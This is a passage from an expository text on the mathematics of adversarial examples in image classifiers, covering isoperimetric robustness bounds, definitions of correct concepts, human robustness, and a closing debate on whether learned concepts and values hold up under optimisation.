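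In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) avoided the problem by using a distribution they knew exactly, the noisy copies of one picture made by adding independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. They assumed that the noise doesn't change the right label. Because the noisy copies follow a Gaussian distribution, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to them whatever the distribution of natural pictures is.

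If a network mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below 1/2, the median noisy copy is within

−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

of an error. For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, this distance is 0.23. In the space of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour pictures in ten classes, the noise itself moves a picture by about 5.5, or more than 20 times as far. To push the nearest errors out to 0.5, a network would have to reduce its error rate in this noise to about one in 3.5 million.

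The theorem concerns noisy pictures, but most attacks start from a clean one. If the boundary near the clean picture is flat, the same formula gives the distance from that picture to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues tested whether real networks behave as if their boundaries were flat. They used three networks trained on CIFAR-10 (one in the ordinary way, one on noisy pictures and one on adversarial examples) and two trained on ImageNet (one in the ordinary way and one on noisy pictures). For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error within a distance of 1 from the clean picture.

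For most pictures, the distance to the nearest error was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The network trained on adversarial examples deviated most, with errors somewhat farther away than predicted. The paper concludes that adversarial examples are about as close as one should expect from how often networks fail in random noise, and that strangely shaped boundaries are not needed to explain them.

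Individual pictures fit the flat-boundary estimate less closely. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of one panda picture "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest "miniature poodle" error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But when the search allowed any wrong label, it found an "indri" (a kind of lemur) at 0.024.

The isoperimetric bound does apply to distances from noisy copies. To measure these, they took 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture and searched for an error near each copy. All five networks came close to the bound, so their errors were nearly as far away as their error rates in noise allowed. On CIFAR-10, training on adversarial examples moved the errors farther away mainly by making errors in noise rarer. On MNIST, however, it made a network more resistant to small perturbations but no better in noise,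 which they attribute to a boundary that is far from flat.

This is good evidence that ordinary image classifiers' vulnerability to adversarial examples and their errors in noise have a common source. It does not explain why they make errors in noise. Ford and colleagues describe them as distinctly worse than people at recognising pictures with added noise, and training on noise does not easily close the gap. In their experiment, a CIFAR-10 network trained on pictures with noise of σ = 0.15 labelled 99.9% of the noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures. An ordinary network labels about 95% of clean test pictures correctly.

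## Bounds that hold for every classifier, including a perfect one

The bounds in the previous section come from expanding a classifier's error region, so they do not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. Shafahi and colleagues instead expand the set of points to which the classifier does not give a particular label. Even a perfect classifier has such a set, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues single out this result because it is not limited to imperfect classifiers.

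The theorem can apply to a perfect classifier because of how Shafahi and colleagues define an adversarial example. A point drawn from class c has one if the classifier gives some point within distance ε a label other than c. This is the corrupted-instance definition, under which it does not matter what people would call the new point. If the classifier is perfect, people would also give the new point a label other than c. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues place the theorem under the changed-prediction definition, but the two definitions agree whenever the classifier labels the original point correctly, and the theorem counts mislabelled originals separately.

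### Why few members of a class are safe

Suppose each class has its own distribution over the unit sphere in n dimensions, and the classifier assigns one label to every point on the sphere. Let V be the maximum density of class c divided by the density of a uniform distribution over the sphere. For example, a class spread evenly over one thousandth of the sphere has V = 1,000.

**Theorem.** If the classifier gives label c to at most half of the sphere, then with probability at least

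1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

a random member of class c either has the wrong label already or has an adversarial example within ε.

**Proof.**

1. Let R be the region with label c. It covers at most half of the sphere, so its complement covers at least half.
2. By Lévy's isoperimetric inequality, the ε-expansion of the complement covers all but a share √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
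3. Call a point safe if it has label c and every point within ε of it has label c too. A safe point is more than ε away from the complement, so it lies in the small share that the expansion missed.
4. The class can put at most V times as much probability into any region as an even spread would. A random member of the class is therefore safe with probability at most V times the share in step 2.

The condition on R excludes at most one class, because two classes cannot both cover more than half of the sphere. The proof does not use the shape of R or the classifier's accuracy.

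In 3,072 dimensions with ε = 0.1, the missed share is about 1.3 parts in 10 million. If the class is spread evenly over a thousandth of the sphere, at most 0.013% of its members are safe. If it is spread evenly over a millionth, at most 13% are safe. Once V exceeds about 7.4 million, the bound drops below zero and gives no information, so the only classes the theorem doesn't constrain are those concentrated in a very small part of the space.

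### The cube version and its corrected constant

For pictures with pixel values between 0 and 1, the corresponding result uses U, the greatest density of the class on the unit cube. If the classifier gives label c to at most half of the cube, a random member of class c has the wrong label or has an l2 adversarial example within ε with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The proof is the same except for step 2. In the cube, the expanded complement misses at most 1 − Φ(√(2π) · ε) of the volume, and a standard estimate for the tail of a bell curve gives the fraction above. The exponent here has π where the original has 2π, because the last line of the original proof mistakenly uses exp(−t²) instead of exp(−t²/2) in the tail estimate.

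Shafahi and colleagues illustrate their paper with attacks of size ε = 10 on an ImageNet classifier. At that size the corrected fraction is exp(−100π)/(20π), or about 10^−138.2, so the bound is informative only if U is below about 10^138. The misprinted exponent would have allowed values of U up to about 5 × 10^274. The limit on U is much stricter for smaller changes. If every value in a 224 by 224 colour picture moves by one 8-bit step, ε is about 1.5 and U must be below about 14,000.

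### What the greatest density measures

Densities in high-dimensional spaces can easily exceed the limit of 10^138. The cube has volume 1, so the average density of any class over the cube is 1. If the greatest density is also 1, the density must be 1 everywhere, and the class would consist of pictures of static, in which every pixel value is uniformly random and independent of the others.

Any regularity in the pictures raises U. Suppose that the 3,072 values of a small colour picture come in 1,536 pairs, that the two values in a pair never differ by more than 0.1, and that the picture is otherwise random. The permitted combinations fill 19% of the unit square, so each pair multiplies the density by about 5.3. The whole picture then has a density of about 10^1108, far above the limit for ε = 10, although the picture would still look like coloured noise. Photographs have much more structure,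 and the densities that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated for real image classes make the bound negative at the perturbation sizes that fool networks.

More dimensions do not settle the matter, because U usually grows with them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues rewrite the bound in terms of γ, the mean squared change per value, which equals ε²/n:

1 − U · exp(−πnγ)/(2π√(nγ)).

U can grow exponentially with n. If the class is spread evenly over a smaller cube with sides of length s, for example, U is 1/sⁿ. The bound is then useful in high dimensions only if πγ is at least about ln(1/s). If U stayed fixed while n grew, any value of γ, however small, would eventually be enough to fool the classifier on nearly every member of the class. For a typical change of 0.1 per value, γ is 0.01, so s has to be about 0.97 or more, which means the class would have to use nearly the full range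 of every pixel.

A high U does not show that a class is safe, because U is a maximum and one small dense region can make it very large while most of the class is spread out and vulnerable. If the pictures lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, they fill no volume and U is infinite. For that case, Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the class some volume, and then applying the theorem to the noisy pictures. They also mention that a classifier could escape the bound by answering "don't know" on most of the cube, though an attacker could still degrade it by pushing pictures into that region.

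### Counting every possible picture equally

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, avoid the density problem by leaving out the data distribution. They count every possible image of a given size and colour depth and weight them equally. Their theorem applies to any class that contains at most half of these images.

For 224 by 224 colour pictures, the bound implies that less than 2.3% of the pictures in such a class keep their label under every change to 584 or fewer of the 150,528 values. If each value has 8 bits, less than 2.3% also keep their label under every change with an l2 size of up to about 6. Two random pictures with these dimensions are typically an l2 distance of 158 apart.

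Dai and Gifford show that no bound that holds for every classifier could be much stronger. Their example is a classifier that adds all the pixel values and checks whether the total is above or below the midpoint. For a random picture of this size, the total typically differs from the midpoint by about 112. Changing one value moves the total by at most 1, so an attacker has to change at least about 112 values to reverse the answer.

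The theorem applies to any rule for labelling pictures, including human judgment, but it covers nearly all possible pictures, not necessarily the ones people take. Most possible pictures look like static, even within many of the classes that a network defines, so every photograph of a cat could belong to the 2.3% that the theorem leaves out.

### Few pixels, and tiny changes to all of them

The choice of distance matters as much as the density. Shafahi and colleagues prove a separate bound for attacks that change only k of the n values, but by any amount. A random member of the class is misclassified or can be attacked this way with probability at least 1 − 2U · exp(−k²/n). For a 224 by 224 colour picture and U = 1, changing 1,500 values, or 1% of them, is enough to produce a wrong label for all but about 6 members in 10 million.

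Researchers often limit attacks by the max norm instead, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with the panda. A change with an l2 size of ε never moves any single value by more than ε, so the cube theorem also holds for the max norm, but there it is nearly useless. A max-norm limit of 1 lets the attacker replace the picture with any other, so only limits well below 1 are interesting. At ε = 0.1 the theorem's lower bound is 1 − 1.54 × U, which is negative for every class because U is never less than 1. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, so adding pixels cannot improve the bound, and it usually makes U larger.

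A better proof would not remove this weakness. A classifier that splits the cube at the middle of one coordinate, as in the earlier example, uses only one pixel value and withstands a max-norm change of 0.1 on 80% of uniformly random pictures. Shafahi and colleagues note that some sets in the cube grow almost as slowly as their bound allows, and they conclude that guarantees of this kind are inherently harder to obtain for the max norm. These guarantees are much stronger on the sphere, because a typical coordinate there is only about 1/√n.

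### Enlarged digits

Networks that classify large photographs are easier to fool than networks that classify MNIST digits, and people often attribute this to the larger number of dimensions. To test this explanation, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the digits by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. This multiplies the number of dimensions by b² without changing the content.

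Enlarging images by a factor of b on each side provably leaves the fundamental limit on robustness unchanged once ε is multiplied by b. Take b = 2, and suppose that every classifier for 28 by 28 digits has adversarial examples within ε for at least a share p of the digits in some class. Any classifier for 56 by 56 digits can also classify the small digits if we enlarge them first. By assumption, changes of size at most ε to the small digits fool this combination on at least a share p of some class. Enlarging makes four copies of each changed value, which doubles the l2 size of the change, so changes of size at most 2ε fool the large classifier on the same share of the enlarged digits.

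The argument also works in reverse. We can apply a classifier for small digits to large ones by averaging each block of four pixels, which shrinks a change of size 2ε to at most ε. The limit for large digits is therefore exactly twice the limit for small ones. The l2 norm of the picture also doubles, so the limit as a fraction of that norm does not change.

The experiments fit this only for networks trained on adversarial examples. For those networks, the curve of vulnerability against ε was twice as wide for 56 by 56 digits as for 28 by 28, and its width doubled again for 112 by 112. With ordinary training, networks for enlarged digits were far more vulnerable than networks for the original ones. The paper attributes this to a weakness of the training process, since the limit had not changed.

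Shafahi and colleagues suspect that adversarially trained networks operate close to the fundamental limit on this task, based on this pattern and on how suddenly the networks fail beyond a certain ε. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the curves would also double if adversarial training fell short of the limit by the same proportion at every size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, mainly because the setting is so simple.

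The second comparison kept the number of dimensions nearly constant and changed the pictures. MNIST digits at 56 by 56 have 3,136 values and CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072, and both collections have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 network was far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The authors attribute at least part of the difference to a lower U, because CIFAR-10 has less correlated neighbouring pixels and more varied classes than the enlarged digits. However, they did not measure U, and CIFAR-10 is harder to learn, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of density.

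"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" concludes that the data distribution matters more than the dimension, and that the question in its title is "ill-posed". Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but the limit depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and how one measures changes to the input. Nobody knows the exact limit for real images, although according to the paper it may be much worse than intuition suggests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, asks whether high-dimensional geometry explains adversarial examples in practice and answers "likely not by itself".

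### Pictures from a smooth generator

Real pictures fill so little of the cube that it may be better to describe how they vary from one another. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, do this with a generative model, a function g that turns a list of d random numbers, called latent variables, into a picture. Each number is drawn independently from a standard bell curve. In a model of faces, the numbers might control lighting or the angle of the head.

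The main assumption is that g is smooth. In the simplest version, moving the latent point by a distance t changes the picture by at most L × t, for some constant L. Any classifier of pictures then also divides up the latent space, since we can label each latent point by the picture it produces. If no class has more than half of the probability, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to the complement of each class, just as Lévy's inequality did on the sphere. Nearly every latent point is a short step from one with a different label, and because g is smooth, a short step in the latent space means a small change in the picture. The share of pictures whose label changes within a distance η is at least

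1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

For η = 2L this is 83%. As in the theorems of Shafahi and colleagues, the classifier need not make any errors. Fawzi and colleagues count any change in its answer as a successful attack.

This formula doesn't include the number of pixels. The latent dimension d matters because the authors scale the pictures so that their typical l2 norm matches that of the latent points, which is about √d. If L is 1, a change of 2L is about 20% of a typical picture's norm when d is 100, but only 2% when d is 10,000. If L grows in proportion to √d, that percentage stays the same as d increases. Each theorem therefore needs many latent dimensions and a map that doesn't stretch distances much.

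*Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) illustrates the effect of latent dimension. It fits models with 1, 10 and 100 latent dimensions to images of handwritten zeros and sixes, then attacks the classifier that would be optimal if each model were true. In the example shown, the classifiers failed at perturbations of l2 size 22.6, 11 and 7 respectively, although the images all had 784 pixels.

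Fawzi and colleagues also show that robustness depends heavily on the shape of the classifier's decision boundary. Labels with a flat boundary in the latent space are the most robust. The opposite extreme is a checkerboard of cubes with side 1 that alternate between two labels. With d = 100, a latent step of 0.05 can change the label of at least 99.4% of points on the checkerboard, but of only 4% when a single flat boundary divides the space in half. The theorem holds for both patterns, so it does little to explain why a particular network is much more fragile than it has to be.

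### How the limits compare with trained networks

To calculate the theorem's limit on robustness, Fawzi and colleagues trained generators with 100 latent dimensions on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers), and estimated how smooth each generator was. They then compared the limit with the robustness of trained networks. The table gives the size of change, as a share of the average image's norm, that is enough to change the label of a quarter of the images.

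| Pictures and networks | Theoretical limit | Measured, when the changed picture must also come from the generator | Measured, for any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, three ordinary networks | 0.36 | 0.031 to 0.033 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, two ordinary networks | 0.10 | 0.005 to 0.006 | 0.0002 |
| CIFAR-10, one adversarially trained network | 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks fail at changes about 500 times smaller than the theorem's upper limit, and the adversarially trained network fails at changes about 50 times smaller. The authors take the gap as a sign that better classifiers may be possible, but they also think the limit is too high because their estimate of smoothness is cautious. In the latent space, where smoothness plays no role, the limit is only about two to six times the measured values. Either way, the theorem does not explain why these networks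 fail at such tiny changes.

The restriction to generated pictures matters surprisingly little in theory. Given any classifier, one can build another that replaces each input with the nearest picture the generator can make and then applies the original classifier. The new classifier gives generated pictures the same labels as before, and its robustness to arbitrary changes is at least half of the original's robustness to changes that produce another generated picture. If the generator only approximates the real pictures, the bound on the average distance to a label change grows by the distance between the real and generated distributions, so it is useful only when the approximation is close.

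Another of their theorems is relevant to transfer, the evidence Fort found most convincing. If two classifiers disagree on at most 1% of pictures, and no class is too close to half the probability, then at least 81% of pictures have a change of size 2L or less that alters both classifiers' answers. Geometry alone can therefore make some attacks work on both classifiers. But the theorem does not imply that both will give the same wrong answer, as networks often do in the cases Fort describes.

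### In-between pictures

A smooth generator with a single latent space has to produce pictures that lie between the classes. An anonymous referee, in the NeurIPS reviews of *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018), thought this made the paper's result irrelevant to the failures of neural networks. A latent point midway between those of two people produces a plausible face that could pass for either, and a small change makes it look like one or the other. Real collections of photographs may contain few such in-between cases, and networks fail on unambiguous pictures. The referee also pointed out that enlarging the generated pictures raises L in proportion, so L does not stay constant as the pictures grow.

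Fawzi and colleagues accept that their assumptions may fail. They write that if people really do resist small changes, then no smooth generator with a very high latent dimension can describe natural images. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, think people seem robust and infer that L may be prohibitively large for real pictures. They favour another explanation, that robust classifiers exist but are too hard to compute from the data. They show that this can happen by constructing an artificial task that a simple linear rule solves. A robust classifier for the task exists, but no efficient algorithm of a broad type can find one.

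Giving each class its own generator can remove the in-between pictures, because no smooth path then has to lead from cats to dogs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, prove a bound for this case. For example, when the permitted change equals the generators' greatest stretch factor, a classifier that gets 5% of each class wrong can have a robust accuracy of at most about 75%. The bound covers only classifiers with an error rate above zero, because the classes may now be far apart and a perfect classifier again has no error region to expand.

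## Whether a correct concept can have adversarial examples

Premise 2 of the geometric reply is that a classifier with correct, or nearly correct, concepts would also have adversarial examples. This claim about concepts is drawn from a result about classifiers, and whether it follows depends on what makes a concept correct. Writers on the subject have at least three different standards in mind.

### Exact, accurate and same-feature concepts

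The most demanding standard is an exact concept, which a classifier has if it labels every possible input as people would, including static and doctored pictures. Davis's worry about the bird classifier in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* assumes something like this standard, since it concerns every image the network calls a bird, including images unlike any photograph.

To be accurate, a concept only has to match human judgments on nearly all natural inputs. Ordinary tests measure this, and modern image classifiers score well on them.

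A same-feature concept classifies a picture by the properties that people use, such as the shape of the ears. A network can be accurate without having such a concept. *Discussion and Author Responses*, a published exchange about the causes of adversarial examples, attributes some of the vulnerability to features that help classify unaltered inputs and that an attacker can reverse. If people do not notice those features, they will not notice when an attacker reverses them.

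It is hard to say when two rules use the same features, because the answer depends on what counts as a feature. In the task with two spheres, the correct rule uses a point's distance from the centre. The ellipsoid network adds up 500 squared coordinates, each with its own weight. If the features are the squared coordinates, the network and the correct rule use the same features and differ only in the weights. If the feature is the distance, the network does not use it unless all its weights are equal. An attacker who moves a point along the inner sphere changes the squared coordinates but not the distance.

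If a classifier's answer depends only on features that people use, the answer can change only when at least one of those features changes. A slight change can be enough, because the classifier may draw the line between two labels in a different place than people do.

The table shows when a correctly labelled input can have an adversarial example. The changed-prediction and corrupted-instance definitions share a column because they are equivalent when the classifier labels the original correctly.

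| Concept | Error-region definition | Changed-prediction and corrupted-instance definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Never, in any number of dimensions | Only where people's label changes too |
| Accurate | Yes, at the classifier's remaining errors | Yes, at those errors and where people's label changes |
| Same-feature | Only if the change alters a feature that people use | Only if the change alters a feature that people use |

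### The dilemma

The first row of the table is awkward for the geometric reply. For an exact concept, the classifier h and the human labelling function c are the same function. An error-region example would need c(x′) to differ from itself, so there are none. Under the other two definitions, the condition becomes c(x′) ≠ c(x), so people also see something different in the changed picture. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that even an ideal classifier can have adversarial examples of these two kinds. The handwritten 9 that becomes a 4 is one of them, but the panda is not, because people see a panda both times.

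In all the cases behind the concept-divergence argument, people give the changed picture the same label as the original, so the three definitions agree and the changed picture lies in the error region. Premise 2 can hold for exact concepts only under a definition that lets a correct answer count as a successful attack, and the examples this produces are not the ones that prompted the argument.

Definitions can shift even within a single paper. Bubeck and colleagues introduce robust learning with the error-region definition, which compares the classifier's answer with the right answer for the new input. Their formal definitions use the corrupted-instance definition, which compares it with the original input's class. They mention in a footnote that some authors also require the right answer to be the same for both inputs. They set that requirement aside, but an argument about concepts has to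 include it.

The two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, show that dimension matters little for an exact concept. A classifier with its boundary midway between them, at radius 1.15, is exactly right if the correct label for any point in between is that of the nearer sphere. No change smaller than 0.15 can move a point on either sphere to the boundary, so the classifier's label for that point stays the same whether there are 5 dimensions, 500 or 5 million. Bubeck and colleagues point out that such a classifier is easy to build, since it only has to compare the input's length with a threshold. They conclude that the difficulty in this task comes from a particular network structure.

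If the permitted change rises to 0.2, the same perfect rule fails on every point under the corrupted-instance definition. An attacker can push any inner point out to radius 1.2, where the classifier correctly answers "outer". The all-classifier theorem does not apply here because it requires the label to cover at most half of the sphere. Each class has its own sphere, so the exact rule gives the whole inner sphere one label.

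### No learner is exact

A defender of the reply can answer that nobody trains an exact classifier. Networks learn from finite data and make some mistakes, so the only realistic question is whether an accurate but imperfect concept would have adversarial examples. We would ordinarily say that someone who mistakes a fox for a cat at dusk still has the concept of a cat. Never making mistakes is a poor test of having a concept, because nobody would pass it.

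This is the better of the defender's two main answers, but it weakens the reply in three ways.

It makes premise 2 depend on the data, because the bounds for small error regions hold only if the inputs are spread out.

Nor do finite data force a classifier to be fragile. Bubeck and colleagues list four possible reasons why known methods produce vulnerable classifiers: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet hit on the right algorithm. They offer a theorem against the explanation from data. Suppose that a finite list of candidate classifiers contains one whose error rate under attack is δ. Choosing the candidate that does best under attack on n training examples then gives an error rate under attack of at most δ + δ′, with probability at least 2/3, once n reaches the order of

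(δ + δ′)/δ′² × ln(number of candidates).

If δ and δ′ are both 1%, the first factor is 200. Even with 2³⁰⁷² candidates, n is only about 430,000, up to a constant factor. n grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but checking every candidate could take exponentially long. Robustness can still require extra data. In a construction by Schmidt and colleagues that the paper discusses, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy in d dimensions, but robustness to small max-norm changes requires a number of examples that grows at least as fast as √d.

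The third weakness is that the answer concedes much of the concept-divergence argument. An accurate classifier with mislabelled neighbours around almost every photograph does not have an exact concept, so if the argument is about exact concepts, its conclusion stands. The remaining dispute is whether an accurate concept deserves to be called the human one. The comparison with the fox at dusk helps the defender less here, because people tend to err on pictures that other people also find hard, whereas networks err on pictures that nobody finds hard. This suggests a difference in features, which a theorem about the size of the error region cannot account for.

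### Vague and missing human labels

The other answer is that "exact" has no clear meaning, because people would disagree about many strange pictures and have no opinion about most of the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues assume that every input has one definite right label, which might come from human judgment. They contrast this with approaches in which an input has only a probability of each label.

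Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, include a "garbage class" in the human labelling function for pictures that no one could label. A good classifier then has to match people only on inputs that people can label. These include many inputs that the data would never contain, because training and test pictures are often a cleaned-up selection of natural ones. A doctored panda, for example, might never occur in nature, but people can label it without hesitation.

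With this repair, the dilemma still holds. It requires definite human labels only for the original and the changed picture, and both labels are clear in the cases that started the debate. Vagueness does weaken arguments that rely on static, or on pictures halfway between a cat and a dog. For example, a network that confidently labels a patch of static an armadillo contradicts no human judgment, except perhaps the judgment that the patch shows nothing.

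### People as a test of the all-classifier theorem

The theorem that covers perfect classifiers applies to any rule that divides up the cube of possible pictures, including the human labelling function, so people can serve as a test case. If its assumptions held for photographs and for changes as small as those that fool networks, a change that small could turn most photographs of cats into pictures that people would not call cats.

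The theorem guarantees that some change of a given size alters the label, but that change need not be one that fools a network. People could therefore keep their label under the changes that fool networks and still have adversarial examples of their own. At an l2 distance of about 1.5 in a 224 by 224 colour picture, nearly all changes are invisible. Even concentrated in one place, a change of that size cannot turn a single black pixel fully white. It is hard to imagine any such change making a clear photograph of a cat stop being one.

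If people do keep their label on nearly all photographs at this size, some assumption of the theorem must fail there. The label "cat" certainly covers less than half of the cube, so the obvious candidate is the density U, which would have to be at least about 14,000 for photographs of cats. That is a very modest figure, since even a weak correlation between neighbouring values raises the density far above it. Human stability is therefore mathematically unsurprising. It is also a counterexample to the stronger version of premise 1, which is a claim about every rule.

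Human robustness is also why Bubeck and colleagues suspect that the stretch factor L in the smooth-generator theorem is prohibitively large for real pictures. Robustness to small changes is weaker evidence for this. If people keep their label on 99% of pictures under every change of size 1.5, the formula requires L to be at least about 2.2. But a generator with 100 latent numbers already needs an L of about 9 to produce photographs that are typically 130 apart. A generator with 10,000 latent numbers would need an L of only 0.9 to do this, so it would have to stretch more to match human robustness. Robustness to changes of this size therefore counts against smooth generators with very many latent dimensions, but not against those with few.

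### Small changes that people do notice

Larger perturbations do change human labels. Tramèr and colleagues took two ImageNet photographs, of a goldfinch and a hermit crab, and replaced the animals with a pineapple and a strawberry. These changes had l2 sizes of 19 and 22, about a sixth of the typical distance between two photographs if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise of the same size would look like faint grain on a 224 by 224 picture. A classifier that still answered "goldfinch" after the swap would be wrong, even though it would be robust under the corrupted-instance definition.

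They use the term "invariance adversarial examples" for inputs altered so that the human label changes but the classifier's label does not. To make them from MNIST digits, they searched the data for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts that do not change a digit's class. They then altered the original to look more like that digit, within a fixed limit on the size of the change. For attacks limited by the number of changed pixels, they grouped the differences between the two digits into clusters and applied only some of them. Changing 20 pixels turned one "3" into a "5". They counted an attack as successful if more than 70% of the people asked agreed on a label other than the original one.

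With a max-norm limit of 0.3, the automatic method changed the label people gave to 21% of the digits, and changes made by hand did so for 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. The attack that limited how many pixels changed, with no fixed limit on how much each one changed, succeeded on 55%. People never switched their label on unaltered digits. These rates come from about 100 digits per automatic attack, and a better search might succeed more often.

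A limit of 0.3 is not much above the 0.25 in the attack by Goodfellow and colleagues, which left the digits readable. Changes of nearly the same size, chosen to mislead people instead of a network, do so in at least a fifth of cases. (At 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey.)

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network that provably keeps the correct original label on 87% of test digits under every max-norm change up to 0.4. It agreed with people on 60% of the automatically altered digits and on 12% of those altered by hand, the latter being about what guessing would achieve. The guarantee explains these scores because it makes the network repeat the original label on most digits, while people gave a different label to 37% of the automatically altered digits and 88% of the hand-altered ones.

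Among the networks tested, the more strongly a network resisted small changes, the more often it disagreed with people on these digits. Even networks that resisted only max-norm changes below 0.1 disagreed with people more often than undefended networks did. The experiments cover only MNIST because no other image dataset had substantially robust networks. The researchers expect the same trade-off on other datasets once such networks exist.

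No simple distance measure matches human judgment. For each picture, there is a smallest change that gives it a different human label. A network that is stable only up to that size can still fail under larger changes that don't alter the human label, and one that is stable beyond it must get some pictures wrong. The paper proves that constructing a distance measure that always puts pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels would be as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because anyone who had such a measure could label a new picture by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

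Human stability can therefore be used as a counterexample to the geometric reply only up to a certain distance. At a distance of about 20, a correct concept does change its label near at least some photographs, much as one would expect from the all-classifier theorem for classes that are spread out enough. A correct concept should make these changes, which are from goldfinch to pineapple.

### Three ways to discount human stability

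A defender might say that people escape the theorem because they can answer "I don't know", which Shafahi and colleagues mention as a way out for classifiers. Suppose that the pictures people would name as something other than a cat fill only one part in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the cube. The isoperimetric inequality then guarantees only that half of the cube is within a distance of about 27 of such a picture, which is very little help to an attacker who wants a wrong name.

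Allowing the answer "I don't know" does not stop an attacker who counts that answer as a success, because mathematically it is one more label. The region outside "cat" still fills more than half of the cube, so the theorem still applies. People do not answer "I don't know" when shown the panda, at least when they have time to look. The option therefore explains how people avoid confident mistakes about static, but not why their answers are stable on clear photographs. An ordinary ImageNet classifier lacks this option and has to choose one of 1,000 labels even for static, which makes some comparisons with people unfair.

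Another suggestion is that human vision discards fine detail, so small changes are lost before people form a judgment. Shafahi and colleagues describe a corresponding defence for networks, compressing or coarsening a picture before classifying it. They think it could help if accuracy does not suffer and the density does not rise much. But coarsening followed by labelling is itself a rule for labelling the original pictures, so any informative bound for the full cube also applies to it. Discarding detail can make a fragile classifier more robust, but only up to that bound.

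The suggestion also commits the defender to the conclusion of the concept-divergence argument, on its most interesting reading. If people are stable because they ignore fine detail, and networks are unstable because they use it, then people and networks rely on different features.

The remaining reply is that people are sometimes fooled. Bubeck and colleagues grant that the human error rate is not zero. The human labelling function cannot be wrong, since it is the standard, but a person glancing at a picture can label it differently than people would on reflection. Like a network, that person has an accurate concept with a small error region. If photographs were spread out enough, the theorems about small error regions would imply that almost every picture is close to one that the person would mislabel.

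Nobody can test decisively whether small changes to an image fool people as they fool networks, because an attacker can use the gradient of the loss to search for such changes against a network but not against a brain. This leaves a gap in the evidence for changes of moderate size, where failing to find one that fools people proves little. The gap matters much less at an l2 distance of 1.5, because people can barely see a change that small.

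### Typical pictures and extreme ones

The standard a concept has to meet depends on what people do with it. This point was central to a debate about whether AI systems could learn human values, which used faces as an example. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile because, if one component such as boredom were left out, the preferred future might be one good moment repeated forever. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that one could equally call human faces fragile, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. Yet systems trained on photographs of faces do not omit the nose. Almost none of the artificial faces she looked at on one website were clearly malformed, although she once saw one made of neon green goo.

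Grace thinks learned values need not match human values exactly, and she expects the gap to shrink with more data. Critics objected that her example, a face generator, is the wrong test because it produces typical faces, whereas a system that pursues a goal looks for whatever scores highest. The picture that a face detector rates as most face-like might look nothing like a face. Defenders of the comparison answered that nobody has to use a model this way, and that modern image generators sample realistic pictures instead of maximising a score. The critics replied that the point of a measure of value is to choose the options that rate highest on it.

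Suppose that one picture in a million is not a face but scores higher than every real face. A user who draws one picture at random has a one-in-a-million chance of getting such an error. A user who draws 10 million pictures and keeps the one with the highest score gets an error more than 99.99% of the time. An accurate concept is therefore good enough for the first user, but the second needs one that is correct wherever the search can reach.

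A single number for the gap between two concepts doesn't show both how rare their disagreements are and how easily a search can find them. The ellipsoid network misclassified only about one input in 10²⁰, yet a search found its mistakes close to ordinary inputs. The geometric reply therefore doesn't solve the problem for anyone who relies on search, because if such errors are unavoidable, a powerful search will keep finding them, whether or not they are evidence of a strange concept. Some of these errors are also more serious than others, since people can recognise a bad image of a face at once and discard it, while a bad plan may look good until someone has carried it out.

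The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts much of the concept-divergence argument but questions its importance. He writes that image models classify pictures in somewhat non-human ways, as adversarial examples show, but may still be reliable enough for practical use, even on inputs unlike their training data. A cat classifier does not have to match human judgment in every case, and people do not all agree either. He would judge how human-like a system is by its overall behaviour instead of its internal workings, so the same-feature standard is largely irrelevant to him. He asks for a concept that is accurate, including on the unfamiliar inputs that a system will receive in use.

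His position doesn't depend on a theorem about high-dimensional spaces. He limits it by accepting, for the sake of argument, that a system which optimises the long-term future extremely hard would need exactly the right values. He hopes instead to build systems that follow instructions safely, where he thinks some error is tolerable. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien motivations, partly because people would find it harder to predict how those motivations will apply in a new case.

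## Whether natural images meet the assumptions

The theorems behind the geometric reply assume that probability is spread out over the input space. People still give a photograph the same label after tiny changes, which suggests that natural images are not spread out in this way, but a defender of the reply can question evidence from human judgment. Researchers have therefore worked out what a distribution must look like for robustness to be possible, and have compared real image collections with that standard.

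### A robust classifier needs a localised class

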